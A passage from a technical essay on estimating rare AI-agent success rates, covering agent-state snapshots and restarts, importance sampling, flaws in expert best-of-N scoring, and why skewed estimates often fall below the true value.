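| E2B | Only if it is inside the saved machine | Yes | Yes |

Developers built these systems to recover from mistakes, which is less demanding than splitting. Cline, for example, lets a user restore old files while keeping the later conversation. This can be useful to a programmer, but in a splitting estimate it would create a state that no run ever reached, in which the agent has read the output of a program that doesn't exist in the restored files.

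E2B saves a whole virtual machine, including its memory, and can start many copies from one snapshot. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that takes snapshots while the agent waits for the language model's reply and restores them within milliseconds. If a program seeded its random-number generator before the snapshot, it will draw the same numbers in every copy, which adds variance to a splitting estimate but no bias.

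Security rules can also change a copy's chance of success. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a copied process loses any action the model has requested but the system hasn't yet carried out, and any permission with a limited number of uses. The system also takes the copy's budget out of what its parent has left. If splitting makes eight copies, each needs the original's permissions and its whole remaining budget, so the evaluator would have to override these rules.

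A snapshot of the agent's machine doesn't capture the outside world. In Wu and colleagues' model, restoring the agent to an earlier state leaves everything outside the agent system as it is. If an agent has opened an email account and the evaluator makes eight copies of the agent, all eight share the account, and the first to change the password locks out the others. The evaluator can avoid this by simulating the outside services and giving each copy its own set. If the test involves several machines, the snapshots must also be from the same moment, or the restored network may combine states that never existed together.

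Even a correct checkpoint can go out of date. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, note that test environments drift with changes to the outside software they depend on.

Settings fixed at the start of a run are easy to overlook because they don't change. They include the model version, the machine's speed and memory, and anything a set-up script drew at random. If a run is copied from a fast machine to a slow one, a success can turn into a timeout. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for command-line agents, reduced this problem. Its developers ran the tasks with far more time, computing power and memory than necessary, then chose limits that don't affect the scores.

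### Clean and messy work

Suppose an agent that passes the first stage of a task leaves clean work half the time and messy work the other half. From clean work it passes the second stage 20% of the time, and from messy work 2%. L'Ecuyer and colleagues, in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, write the success rate of a stage as

$$p_k=\int p_k(x)\,dG_{k-1}(x),$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the chance of passing stage $k$ from state $x$ and $G_{k-1}$ is the entrance distribution. Here that is $0.5\times0.20+0.5\times0.02 = 11\%$, and restarting from actual arrivals gives this figure on average. A clean state prepared by a human gives 20%. Extra runs only make the wrong number more precise.

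Restarting from actual arrivals still requires enough of them. With ten arrivals, variation in the share of clean ones alone causes a relative error of 26%. Højmark and colleagues' outlier came from only seven arrivals.

If later stages also have success rates of 20% from clean work and 2% from messy work, and work stays clean or messy, the error from starting in the clean prepared state hardly grows. After $k$ further stages the estimate is $0.2^k$ and the true rate is $0.5\times0.2^k+0.5\times0.02^k$, so the estimate is always less than twice the true rate. In general, if a share $s$ of actual arrivals have prospects at least as good as the prepared state's, the estimate is at most $1/s$ times the true rate. If the agent matches the human's work in only one of a thousand arrivals, that limit is 1,000 times the true rate, and if it never does, there is no limit. Starting from a messy prepared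 state makes the estimate too low, by a factor that grows without limit as stages are added. The factor is 5.5 after one further stage and about 500 after three.

An evaluator who can tell clean work from messy work could correct the estimate without copying any runs. They would test the agent from one prepared state of each kind and weight the results by how often the agent leaves each kind. In the theory of Glasserman and colleagues, the record of the highest level reached becomes a Markov process once it also includes the state in which the trajectory entered that level. A matrix then gives the probabilities of moving from each entry state at one level to each entry state at the next. The matrix is tiny with two kinds of work, but an agent's transcripts are almost all different, so the method works only if a few categories capture everything that matters for the later stages.

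### A cause that nobody sees

Unlike messy work, the factor in Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' hidden-cause example is not visible. It is favourable with probability $r$ and decides whether both stages succeed, so testing the stages separately and multiplying their success rates gives $r^2$ instead of the true rate $r$.

Restarting an agent from a copied run gives a correct estimate only if the copy keeps every factor that affects both stages. Suppose a set-up script leaves a certain port open in one network in a thousand, and each stage succeeds exactly when that port is open. If the evaluator copies the network along with the agent, every run that passed the first stage also passes the second. The estimate then averages one in a thousand, which is correct, even if the evaluator doesn't know about the port. If the evaluator instead restores the agent's conversation and files in a newly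 built network, the set-up script runs again and leaves the port open only one time in a thousand. The estimate then averages one in a million.

The size of the error follows from a standard identity. Let $s_1(Z)$ and $s_2(Z)$ be the chances of passing the two stages when the hidden factor has value $Z$, and suppose that nothing else connects the stages. Then

$$P(\text{both}) = E[s_1(Z)\,s_2(Z)] = E[s_1(Z)]\,E[s_2(Z)] + \operatorname{Cov}\big(s_1(Z),s_2(Z)\big).$$

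Testing the two stages separately measures the first term but misses the covariance, which is $r-r^2$ in the extreme example. A factor that helps in one stage and hurts in the other, like the quick hack described earlier, makes the covariance negative.

The example also shows why Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues require their caps on success rates to hold after every possible history. The success rate at the second milestone is $r$ on average, but 1 after a success at the first.

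### Restarting coding agents 36,000 times

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured an agent's committor directly. To find where failed runs had gone wrong, they restarted agents from many points along those runs and counted how often the restarts succeeded. Their main agent combined the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B with simple agent software and had a limit of 100 steps. It made eight attempts at each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. It fixed 77 of the bugs on every attempt and never fixed 28 of them.

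Shen and colleagues took failed runs only from the 21 tasks with two to six successes. To rebuild the state at a given step, they opened a fresh container (an isolated copy of the software environment) and reran the recorded commands. After each command, they compared the output, return code and changed files with the original record, ignoring differences such as timestamps and memory addresses. If anything else differed, they dropped the run. Of the 94 runs they checked, which included some successful ones and some spares, 70 passed.

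The remaining 47 failed runs gave 15,576 continuations, about 331 each. In every continuation, the agent received the recorded messages with nothing added, the rebuilt files, its unused steps, and a new random seed. A saved container image holds files but no running programs, so an agent that had left a server running in the background would have lost it.

One of these runs, on a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, shows why saving the files alone is not enough. From step 5, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6 the agent ran a harmless search command and turned to the wrong part of the code, and from there 0 of 32 succeeded. It had not yet edited any project file, so a checkpoint of the project's files would have been the same at both steps. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest estimated drop in the success rate came no later than the first edit.

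### How well the restarts matched the original runs

Shen and colleagues tested the restart procedure by restarting five runs from step zero, eight times each, and comparing the results with the eight original runs of each task. In total, 14 of 40 restarts succeeded, compared with 18 of 40 original runs, and none of the five per-task differences was statistically significant. The test is weak because, with eight runs on each side, even a fall from four successes to none would not have been significant. It also checks the random seeds and the grading but barely tests the copying of conversation and files, since at step zero there is no conversation or changed file to restore.

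A stronger control would be to pick complete runs at random, regardless of outcome, and restart them all at, say, step 20. The average success rate of the continuations should equal that of the original runs, counting any run that ended before step 20 by its original outcome. Splitting is unbiased for the same reason. Shen and colleagues continued only failed runs, whose prospects at step 20 were probably worse than average, so their data can't provide this check.

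They also repeated their measurements at 30 points with new seeds. The number of successes out of eight was the same at 21 points, but at 15 of those it was zero both times. This agreement shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that the copy is complete, because a copy that always lacked the same file would be just as repeatable.

The shrinking step budget also had a clear effect. Of all continuations, 31% used up their remaining steps and failed. The share was 6% when the original run had submitted an answer and 62% when it had run out of steps. Shen and colleagues repeated the restarts on ten runs, giving each restart the full 100 steps. The largest drop in the success rate then came later in four of the ten runs and never earlier. In two it moved to the last step, so with more steps the agent could still have fixed the bug even that late. A checkpoint that resets the step counter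 would make such nearly expired runs look promising.

The pattern was similar for a weaker agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, but the budget mattered more. Shen and colleagues could replay 72% of its runs and made 20,720 continuations from 60 failures, of which 58% ran out of steps.

Choosing restart points by their results can inflate the estimated success rate. To test whether abandoning a failing run helps, Shen and colleagues picked the points where starting over looked clearly better than continuing, then made 240 fresh runs, each limited to the steps that were left. They had predicted a success rate of 45% and observed 39%. For 13 of the 30 runs involved, the chosen point was the very beginning, so the prediction was the task's original success rate. The fresh runs' success rate was below that in nine cases and above it in none. Shen and colleagues attribute this to selection, because a task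 was more likely to qualify if its first eight runs had been lucky. An evaluator who picks promising states by their results needs to leave those results out of the estimate to avoid the same bias.

### Low success rates, networks and discarded runs

The experiments show that copying an agent's conversation, files and remaining steps is feasible at large scale, and that copies with new seeds can end differently. They provide less evidence about rare successes. The tasks behind the restarts had success rates of 25% to 75%. Shen and colleagues declare a run past its "point of no return" once the 95% upper bound on its success rate is below 15%, which can happen after 24 failures in a row. In a search for a one-in-a-million success, a state with a 1% chance would be extremely valuable, and 24 failures are too few to distinguish it from a hopeless one. The containers also had no network access,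 so the experiments did not test whether an evaluator can restore outside accounts and services.

Discarding runs that the evaluator cannot restore is a more serious problem for a rare-event estimate. Let $\rho$ be the share of arrivals at a level that the evaluator can restore, and let $q_R$ and $q_N$ be the average chances of success from restorable and unrestorable arrivals. The correct average is $\rho q_R+(1-\rho)q_N$, but an evaluator who drops the unrestorable arrivals measures $q_R$.

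With $\rho=70/94$, as in the coding experiment, the measured rate is at most 1.34 times too high, which happens if the dropped arrivals never lead to success. Over six levels with the same $\rho$, it could be up to about six times too high. The measured rate can also be too low, by any factor. If restorable arrivals succeed 1% of the time and the others 10%, it is 3.3 times too low, and if only the others can succeed, the measured rate is zero.

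Shen and colleagues trace the failed replays to commands that print a new random value each time, such as a token or a generated name. The first mismatch typically came at step 17, and 22 of the 24 mismatches were in the printed output. Such mismatches may be harmless when an agent fixes bugs, but an agent that breaks into a network has to obtain session tokens and one-time codes. The runs that get furthest could therefore be the least likely to replay successfully.

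An evaluator who uses splitting knows during the run when the agent reaches a level, so they can snapshot the live machines at that moment instead of replaying commands later. The copies then contain the original random values. If some arrivals still can't be restored, the evaluator can count them as failures instead of dropping them, so that the estimate can be too low on average but not too high.

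The same rule applies to crashes. Shen and colleagues excluded and replaced 178 continuations in which the system had killed a process, most of them on a task where the natural wrong fix creates an endless loop. They note that the replacements can only raise the estimated success rate on that task.

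## Importance sampling, from a biased random walk to expert help

Importance sampling runs an altered process and reweights the results. It needs no saved states because every run starts from the beginning. It works extremely well on the random walk because the change in every probability is known. An expert who helps an agent also changes the agent's probabilities, but DeepMind's method for scoring such help does not measure how much they change.

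### The walk with its step probabilities swapped

The original walk from 1 to 20 goes up with probability 0.4 and succeeds with probability $1.50\times10^{-4}$. Swap the step probabilities, so that it goes up with probability 0.6, and a third of the runs reach 20. Any walk that gets from 1 to 20 takes 19 more steps up than down. Each step up contributes $0.4/0.6 = 2/3$ to the weight and each step down contributes $3/2$, so every step down cancels a step up. All successes therefore have the same weight,

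$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^{19} = 4.51\times10^{-4}.$$

Multiplied by the new success probability of 0.3334, this gives $1.50\times10^{-4}$ again.

With equal weights, the only uncertainty is in the number of successes. For 4,000 runs, which take about 113,000 steps, the relative error is $\sqrt{0.6666/(4{,}000\times0.3334)}$, or 2.2%. With 124,000 steps, the relative error was 18% for multilevel splitting and 52% for direct sampling.

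If the target moves from 20 to 40, the probability falls to $4.5\times10^{-8}$, but a third of the swapped walks still succeed. The relative error stays at 2.2%, although the walks get about twice as long. This estimator has bounded relative error, which means that for a fixed number of runs, the relative error stays below some limit however rare the event becomes. Bai and colleagues point out that the number of runs needed for a given relative error then stays bounded too. L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* (2010), note that in queueing and finance the best available estimators often have only a weaker property, logarithmic efficiency. The number of runs may then grow as the event gets rarer, but more slowly than any power of $1/p$.

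### Pushing too hard

Swapping the probabilities looks like a lucky guess, but there is a reason for it. Suppose the altered walk goes up with probability $a$. A success with $d$ steps down has $19+d$ steps up, so its weight is

$$\left(\frac{0.4}{a}\right)^{19}\left[\frac{0.24}{a(1-a)}\right]^{d}.$$

At $a=0.6$ the square bracket equals 1, so the length of the walk drops out of the expression. In *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests*, Siegmund (1976) proved that the corresponding choice is best for a wide class of walks as the upper boundary moves farther away. He studied statistical tests that collect data until the evidence crosses an upper or lower limit, where the rare event is crossing the wrong one.

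Other values of $a$ also give an unbiased estimate, with very different errors:

| Probability of a step up | Runs that reach 20 | Relative error with 4,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (direct sampling) | 0.015% | 129% |
| 0.50 | 5% | 9.5% |
| 0.60 | 33% | 2.2% |
| 0.65 | 46% | 4.2% |
| 0.70 | 57% | infinite |

At 0.70, more than half of the runs succeed, but the variance is infinite. The square bracket is then 1.14, so the weight grows by 14% with every step down. The longer a walk wanders before reaching 20, the less likely it is under the proposal, but its squared weight grows faster than its probability shrinks. A good proposal produces the different kinds of success in roughly the right proportions, and a high success rate is no evidence that it does.

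### The ideal proposal

The ideal proposal is the original process conditioned on success. It produces only successes, in the same proportions as the original process, so every run has weight exactly $p$. *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019) notes that a single run then gives $p$ exactly, but that this is of little use because constructing the proposal requires knowing $p$.

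For a process that moves in steps, the ideal proposal multiplies the probability of each step from $x$ to $y$ by $q(y)/q(x)$, where $q$ is the committor, which is also the ideal score for splitting. On the walk, the ideal probability of a step up is $0.4\,q(x+1)/q(x)$. This is 1 at position 1, where a step down would end the run, 0.76 at position 2, 0.68 at position 3 and 0.604 at position 10. The swapped walk is almost ideal except near 0, where nearly all its failures happen.

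Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, show that in a fairly general setting the number of runs needed is about $e^{D}$. Here $D$ measures how far the proposal is from the target, and equals the average, over the target distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of target probability to proposal probability. If the target is the distribution of successful walks, this ratio is always 3 for the swapped walk, so $e^D=3$. For direct sampling it is always $1/p$, so $e^D$ is 6,650.

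L'Ecuyer and colleagues show that even a fairly good approximation to $q$ can make the variance hard to estimate. Their example system has two types of component, with two components of each type, and fails when both components of one type are down. With one choice of failure rates, the system fails about once in a million cycles, practically always through the first type. The proposal makes these failures common, but a failure through the second type comes up only once in $10^{12}$ runs, with a weight 10,000 times the true failure probability. As the components get more reliable, the relative error, already small, shrinks, but the fourth moment, which determines how well one can estimate the variance from the runs, grows without limit. Sampling failures through the second type more often fixes the problem.

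When an event can happen by two routes, importance sampling can also have higher variance than direct sampling. Suppose the event happens by route A with probability $9\times10^{-7}$ and by route B with probability $10^{-7}$, and a proposal produces A half the time and B once in a billion runs. A success by route B then has weight 100, and the variance is ten times that of direct sampling. In *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, Glasserman and Wang (1997) found such failures, including infinite variance, for proposals that follow standard theory. In their examples, the rare event can typically occur in more than one way.

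### Successes the proposal cannot produce

A large variance leaves the estimate's average correct, but the average is wrong if the proposal gives some successful trajectory zero probability. If the altered walk only steps up, every run reaches 20 in 19 steps and has weight $0.4^{19} = 2.7\times10^{-8}$. The estimate then has zero variance but is 5,500 times too low, because it leaves out every success with a step down.

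The condition concerns only successes, since a proposal may exclude failures, as the ideal one does. A simple way to satisfy it is to use the original process for a random tenth of the runs and the altered process for the rest, and to calculate every weight from the mixture. No weight can then exceed ten. (Angell and colleagues, who build proposals by altering a language model, mix in the original model at each token for the same reason.)

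When no other method got an agent to succeed, DeepMind multiplied the probabilities that the model assigned to each token of a human-written solution. This corresponds to the random walk that only steps up. The product is a lower bound on the success rate and may be far below it. If the model gives each token of a 40-token command a probability of 0.7, that exact text has a probability of $6\times10^{-7}$, even if the model nearly always runs some equivalent command.

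### Expert best-of-N

Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind tried something less drastic first. Their expert best-of-N method lets a person steer the agent without writing anything. Højmark and colleagues describe the procedure. Each time the agent has to act, the evaluator samples $N$ possible actions from the model and sorts them from the most to the least likely. An expert goes down the list and takes the first action that seems to make progress. If that is the action in position $i$, the expert's help counts as

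$$\log_2\big(i(i+1)\big)\ \text{bits}.$$

The first position costs 1 bit, the second 2.6 and the sixteenth 8.1. The formula comes from information theory, where identifying an item that has prior probability $r$ takes $-\log_2 r$ bits. The prior here is $1/(i(i+1))$, which declines with $i$ and adds up to 1 over an endless list. Adding the bits over the whole run and converting back gives the estimated success rate,

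$$\hat p = \prod_j \frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)} .$$

Højmark and colleagues recognised this as a form of importance sampling. The proposal distribution is the agent acting with the expert's help, and the factor $1/(i(i+1))$ takes the place of the importance weight. But the correct weight is the probability of the action under the model alone divided by its probability with the expert's help, and the formula measures neither probability.

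### The correct weight for a simple expert

The correct weight is easy to derive if the expert follows a simple rule. Suppose that at some step the model has probability $g$ of sampling an acceptable action. The expert looks at $N$ independent samples and picks one of the acceptable ones at random. If none are acceptable, the run fails. We assume for now that the agent can never succeed after an unacceptable action.

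At least one sample is acceptable with probability $1-(1-g)^N$. Given that, the chosen action is distributed like the model's own acceptable actions, so action $a$, which has probability $p(a)$ under the model, comes up with probability $p(a)/g$. The two factors together give

$$q(a) = \big[1-(1-g)^N\big]\,\frac{p(a)}{g}, \qquad w=\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} = \frac{g}{1-(1-g)^N}.$$

Here $q$ is the proposal's probability, not the committor. With $N=1$ the expert has no choice, so the weight is 1. As $N$ grows, the weight tends to $g$, because in the limit the expert always finds an acceptable action, while the agent alone finds one with probability $g$. On a trivial step, $g=1$ and the weight is 1 for every $N$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the same kind of formula for a program that keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs.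 In their example, two outputs are equally likely and the program returns the better one with probability $1-2^{-n}$, which is the case $g=1/2$.

When an expert writes an action instead of choosing one, the importance weight is much smaller. The proposal then produces that text with certainty, so the weight equals the text's probability under the model, which is close to zero for text the model would almost never write.

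### Too low on easy steps, too high on hard ones

The factor $1/(i(i+1))$ is at most one half, even when every sampled action is fine. A task of twenty trivial steps therefore gets an estimate of at most $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, although the agent almost always completes it. The same flaw gives eight trivial steps a score of 8 bits, almost exactly the same as one hard step where only the last of 16 actions would work. Højmark and colleagues use this kind of comparison to show that no formula can correct the score afterwards by converting bits into success rates.

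How wrong the factor is on a single step depends on the order of the list. Sorting by likelihood tends to put short actions first, since every further token lowers the probability of the text, and this has little to do with whether an action is useful. Suppose, then, that the order is effectively random. With 16 samples, the factor averages:

| Fraction acceptable, $g$ | Average factor, failed runs counted as zero | Average factor, successful runs only |
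|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.082 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.0093 | 0.062 |
| 0.001 | 0.00094 | 0.059 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000094 | 0.059 |

With failed runs counted as zero, a correct method's factor would average $g$. This factor is worst on easy steps, where it is too low by half. It is nearly right on hard steps because, when $g$ is small, the first acceptable action appears in any given position with probability about $g$, and the factors over all positions add up to almost 1.

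Højmark and colleagues, however, left failed runs out of the average, because a probability of zero would correspond to infinitely many bits. This omission produces the last column. Once a run has succeeded at a very hard step, the single acceptable action was equally likely to be in any of the 16 places, so the factor averages 1/17 however small $g$ was. The factor is never below $1/272$, whatever the order. An agent that gets a step right once in a million attempts would therefore appear to succeed at least 3,700 times as often as it does. For dangerous tasks this is the more interesting error, because it arises where the success rate is very small and makes the estimate too high, whereas the published experiments found estimates that were too low.

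### Results on the ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tried the method on the ten tasks they had used for milestones, with 16 sampled actions per step and three runs per task. The last column of the table shows the Expert Completion Ratio, an alternative they also tested.

| Task | Complete runs, final answer only | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
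| Debug a script | 40% | 5.0% | 29.8% |
| Running time to the Moon | 25% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 48% | 1.7% | 36.4% |
| Scavenger hunt through files | 79% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| Food sales table | 95% | 5.5% | 69.6% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 29% | 1.7% | 36.6% |
| Volume of freon | 91% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 0.4% | 98.4% |

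Expert best-of-N underestimated the success rate on every task, by factors from about 4 to several hundred, and its estimates were largely unrelated to the actual rates. The clearest case is repeated doubling, in which the agent submits a number, doubles it, submits the result and so on for eight milestones. If the expert accepts the first action on the list eight times in a row, the estimate is $2^{-8} = 0.39\%$, which matches the published figure, while the true rate is 96%.

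The estimate for the hardest task has the smallest relative error. That fits the calculation above, but one task with three runs is weak support. None of the ten tasks has a success rate low enough to test whether the method overestimates rare successes.

### The Expert Completion Ratio

The Expert Completion Ratio uses a count instead of the position on the list. The evaluator samples $N$ actions, ten in the experiment, and keeps duplicates. The expert counts the number $M$ that make progress, then continues with the best one. The ratio $M/N$ estimates the step's success rate, and the estimate for the task is essentially the product of these ratios over all steps. A failed run counts as zero.

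At a trivial step, $M/N$ is 1, so the step no longer lowers the estimate. The estimates missed the true rates by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 55 for expert best-of-N and 14 for milestones on the same tasks. The new method's main advantage over milestones is therefore that nobody has to define them.

The method makes two assumptions, which bias its estimate in opposite directions. One is that the agent never succeeds after an action the expert rejected. Suppose a tenth of the actions are acceptable and lead to success half the time, while the rest lead to success 5% of the time because the agent notices its mistake. The true rate is $0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.05 = 9.5\%$, but the method estimates 5%. The underestimate is larger for agents that are good at correcting themselves. This may partly explain the large gaps on the freon and scavenger-hunt tasks, where agents also often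 reached the right answer without passing the milestones in order.

The other assumption is that the chosen branch is typical of the acceptable ones, but the expert deliberately picks the best. Say five of ten equally likely actions make progress. One leads to a state from which the agent finishes 80% of the time, and the other four lead to states from which it finishes 10% of the time. The true rate is $0.1\times0.8+0.4\times0.1=12\%$. Because the expert follows the best branch, the estimate averages $0.5\times0.8=40\%$.

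This error is easy to fix by picking at random among the acceptable actions. In the example, the average is then $0.5\times(0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.1)=12\%$, which is correct. The ratio $M/N$ has mean $g$ if runs without an acceptable action count as zero, and mean $g/(1-(1-g)^N)$ among the remaining runs. It is therefore an unbiased estimate of the correct weight, and it can be computed without knowing $g$.

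An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. A six-step task with $g=0.1$, where all acceptable actions are equally good, has a true success rate of one in a million. With 16 samples per step, each step multiplies the mean square of the estimate, relative to the square of its mean, by $1+0.9/1.6=1.5625$. Three runs give a relative error of 210%, and a hundred runs give 37%. Direct sampling would need about seven million complete runs to reach 37%.

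### Reweighting that allows for recovery

The assumption about rejected actions can go too, if the expert's preferences affect only the odds. Let the expert look at the $N$ sampled actions and assign each a probability $\pi_j$ of being chosen. A random number generator makes the choice, and the step gets the weight $1/(N\pi_j)$. If $V_j$ is the agent's chance of finishing the task after action $j$, the weighted average over the choices is

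$$\sum_{j=1}^N \pi_j\,\frac{V_j}{N\pi_j} = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N V_j .$$

The right-hand side is the average prospect of $N$ ordinary samples from the model, and its expected value is the agent's chance of success without help. Applying this at every step makes the product of the weights an unbiased estimate of the unaided success rate, with failed runs counted as zero. Picking at random among $M$ acceptable actions is the special case $\pi_j = 1/M$, which gives $M/N$ again.

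An evaluator could, for example, reserve 90% of the probability for the actions the expert has marked and spread the other 10% over all 16. If the expert marks one action, choosing it has weight 0.069, and choosing any other has weight 10. If the expert marks all 16 or none, the choice is uniform and the weight is 1, so twenty trivial steps still give an estimate near 1. Spreading the 10% over all actions allows the estimate to count runs that succeed after several rejected actions, but it gives those runs very large weights.

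Højmark and colleagues object to expert best-of-N partly because it depends on a person reading many actions at every step, and different people would choose differently. Under this rule, those differences don't bias the estimate because the odds are known, though a poor expert makes it noisier. The expert must still judge up to 480 actions in a run of 30 messages with 16 candidates each. The rule doesn't require the model's token probabilities, which developers of closed models often don't reveal.

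None of this can be reconstructed from a list of positions. A study would have to record the following:

| Record | Why the weights need it |
|---|---|
| Every sampled action, including duplicates, and the sampling settings | Fifteen copies of one command and one of another look like an even split once duplicates are gone |
| The probability of choosing each action, fixed before the draw | The weight is $1/(N\pi_j)$, and an expert who simply takes a favourite has no known $\pi_j$ |
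| The conversation the agent saw afterwards | Rejected drafts left in the conversation act as hints |
| Anything the expert wrote | Written actions and hints need a different weight |
| The outcome of every run, including those the expert gave up on | Leaving out failures makes the average too high |

An expert's hint is harder to correct for than an expert's choice between the agent's own actions, because a hint can change every later action. An evaluator with access to the model's token probabilities can compute the weight by dividing each token's probability without the hint by its probability with the hint, then multiplying these ratios over all the tokens the agent writes after the hint. Over thousands of tokens, even small differences multiply into weights that vary by many orders of magnitude. An evaluator who wants a usable estimate should therefore let experts choose between actions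 but keep their advice out of the conversation.

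## Why most estimates can fall below the true value

Proper restarts and correct weights make estimates right on average, but most individual estimates can still be too low. This happens when the distribution of estimates is skewed, with a few very high values balancing many low ones. The median estimate can then be far below the true probability.

### Three examples

Suppose a task has two milestones, each with a success rate of 1/20 from every starting state, so the true success rate is 1/400. The evaluator makes ten runs for each milestone. At least one of the ten runs passes a given milestone with probability $1-0.95^{10}=0.40$. The estimate is positive only if this happens at both milestones, so it is positive in 16% of evaluations and zero in the other 84%.

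The smallest possible positive estimate is $\frac1{10}\cdot\frac1{10}=\frac1{100}$, which is four times the true rate. The positive estimates average about six times the true rate, so the average of all estimates, including the zeros, equals the true rate. An agent with this success rate would still have a 92% chance of completing the task at least once in a thousand attempts. With 100 runs per milestone, the estimates are split much more evenly, with 58% too low, 3% exactly right and 39% too high.

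Some skewness remains even when a method works as well as it can. In ideal adaptive splitting, which removes the worst trajectory in each round and uses the committor as its score, the estimate multiplies many factors. Errors in a product act as ratios. An estimate that is twice the true value $p$ is too high by $p$, but one that is half the true value is too low by only $p/2$, so the low estimates have to be more numerous. Bréhier and colleagues give the limiting distribution for a large number $n$ of trajectories:

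$$\frac{\hat p}{p} \approx \exp\!\left(\sigma Z-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right),\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{-\ln p}{n},$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal random number. The mean of this expression is 1 and its median is $e^{-\sigma^2/2}$. For $p=10^{-6}$ and 100 trajectories, $\sigma^2$ is 0.138, so the median is 7% below the true value. About 57% of estimates are too low, and 95% lie between 0.45 and 1.9 times the true value. With only ten trajectories, the median drops to about half the true value.

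The effect is much larger when a method can miss a whole route to the event. Suppose the true probability is $10^{-6}$, and 90% of it comes from a route that only one evaluation in fifty discovers. The other 49 measure the remaining route accurately and report about $10^{-7}$. For the average to be right, the evaluation that discovers the main route must report $x$, where

$$0.98\times10^{-7}+0.02\,x=10^{-6}\quad\Rightarrow\quad x\approx4.5\times10^{-5}.$$

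So 98% of evaluations are ten times too low, 2% are 45 times too high, and none is close to the truth.

### Two channels between two valleys

Bréhier and colleagues observed this kind of behaviour in simulations of a particle moving randomly in a landscape with two deep valleys. The particle starts near the bottom of the left valley, and the rare event is reaching the bottom of the right one before falling back. It can cross by an upper channel, which passes through a shallow third valley, or by a lower channel, which goes over a single pass. They ran adaptive splitting with 100 trajectories millions of times for each of three scores: the distance from the left valley, the closeness to the right valley, and the horizontal position.

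The table shows two million repetitions with each of two scores, at the highest temperature tried. The true probability is about $1.7\times10^{-9}$, and about 70% of it comes from the upper channel.

| | Distance from the left valley | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitions with a positive estimate | 81% | 99% |
| Share of these that used only the upper channel | 45% | 0.08% |
| Average estimate from the upper channel only | $2.7\times10^{-9}$ | $2.3\times10^{-6}$ |
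| Average estimate from the lower channel only | $2.3\times10^{-9}$ | $5.5\times10^{-10}$ |
| Average of all repetitions | $1.7\times10^{-9}$ | $2.4\times10^{-9}$ |

The horizontal score gives a positive estimate in nearly every repetition, so it looks better at first. But fewer than one repetition in a thousand goes through the upper channel alone, and the estimates from those repetitions are on average more than a thousand times too high. A series of 100 repetitions has a 92% chance of containing none of them, and the expected average of a series without them is only a third of the true probability.

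Nearly all repetitions ended with every successful trajectory in the same channel. After many rounds of copying, the survivors descend from very few of the original trajectories. In one example with 20 trajectories, all the survivors came from two ancestors. A large number of successes at the end is therefore not evidence that the simulation explored many routes.

Estimates are noisy even with the distance score, the better of the two. The widths of the published confidence intervals imply that a single estimate has a standard deviation of about 14 times the true value with the distance score and more than 700 times with the horizontal score. In a series of six million repetitions with the horizontal score, the 100 largest estimates accounted for 60% of the average.

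At lower temperatures the event is rarer and the problem is worse. When the true probability was around $6\times10^{-11}$ and the score was closeness to the right valley, the 100 largest of six million estimates made up more than 90% of the average. Without them, the average was about a fifth of the value obtained with the distance score. At a still lower temperature, the confidence intervals for the three scores did not overlap even after six million repetitions. The results then seem to depend on the score, although the estimates have the same mean for all three. Bréhier and colleagues say this "apparent bias" is well known for splitting methods in general.

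Rarity alone does not cause these fluctuations. On a different landscape with a single pass, four different scores gave similar results with similar noise. When the landscape was reshaped to have two equally good passes, the probability stayed about the same, but estimates with the horizontal score, the only one that treats the two passes unequally, fluctuated far more than the others. Bréhier and colleagues conclude that a good score keeps the competing routes in roughly the same proportions at every level.

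### A loaded coin that covers one side

Importance sampling can miss a route too. The probability of getting at least 75 heads or at least 75 tails in 100 tosses of a fair coin is $5.64\times10^{-7}$, half from each side. If the proposal is a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, 55% of runs have at least 75 heads, and 10,000 runs give an estimate of about $2.82\times10^{-7}$, half the true value, with an observed relative error of 2%.

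That is half the true value. The estimate is unbiased because the loaded coin can produce 75 tails, but that happens only once in $7\times10^{24}$ runs. Such a run would have a weight of at least $1.5\times10^{18}$. The true variance is more than $10^{18}$ times that of direct sampling, but practically no one who uses this proposal will see any sign of it.

In Glasserman and Wang's counterexamples to the standard theory, the variance can shrink more slowly than that of direct sampling as the event gets rarer, or even grow. For each example, they also constructed an efficient alternative that gives explicit weight to the less likely paths the standard theory neglects. In the coin example, the fix is to choose at random, before each run, between a coin loaded towards heads and one loaded towards tails, and to calculate the weights from the mixture. With 10,000 runs, the relative error is again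 2%, but the estimate is now near the true value.

The repair works only if someone knows that the event can also happen with 75 tails. Drawing a tenth of the runs from the original process prevents the enormous variance, but there is still a 99.97% chance that none of 10,000 runs has 75 tails, in which case the estimate will be half the true value.

### How many runs would be enough

The rule from Chatterjee and Diaconis requires about $e^D$ runs, where $D$ is an average of logarithms of probability ratios. They also proved that with far fewer runs, the estimate is very likely to be too low if these logarithms stay close to their average.

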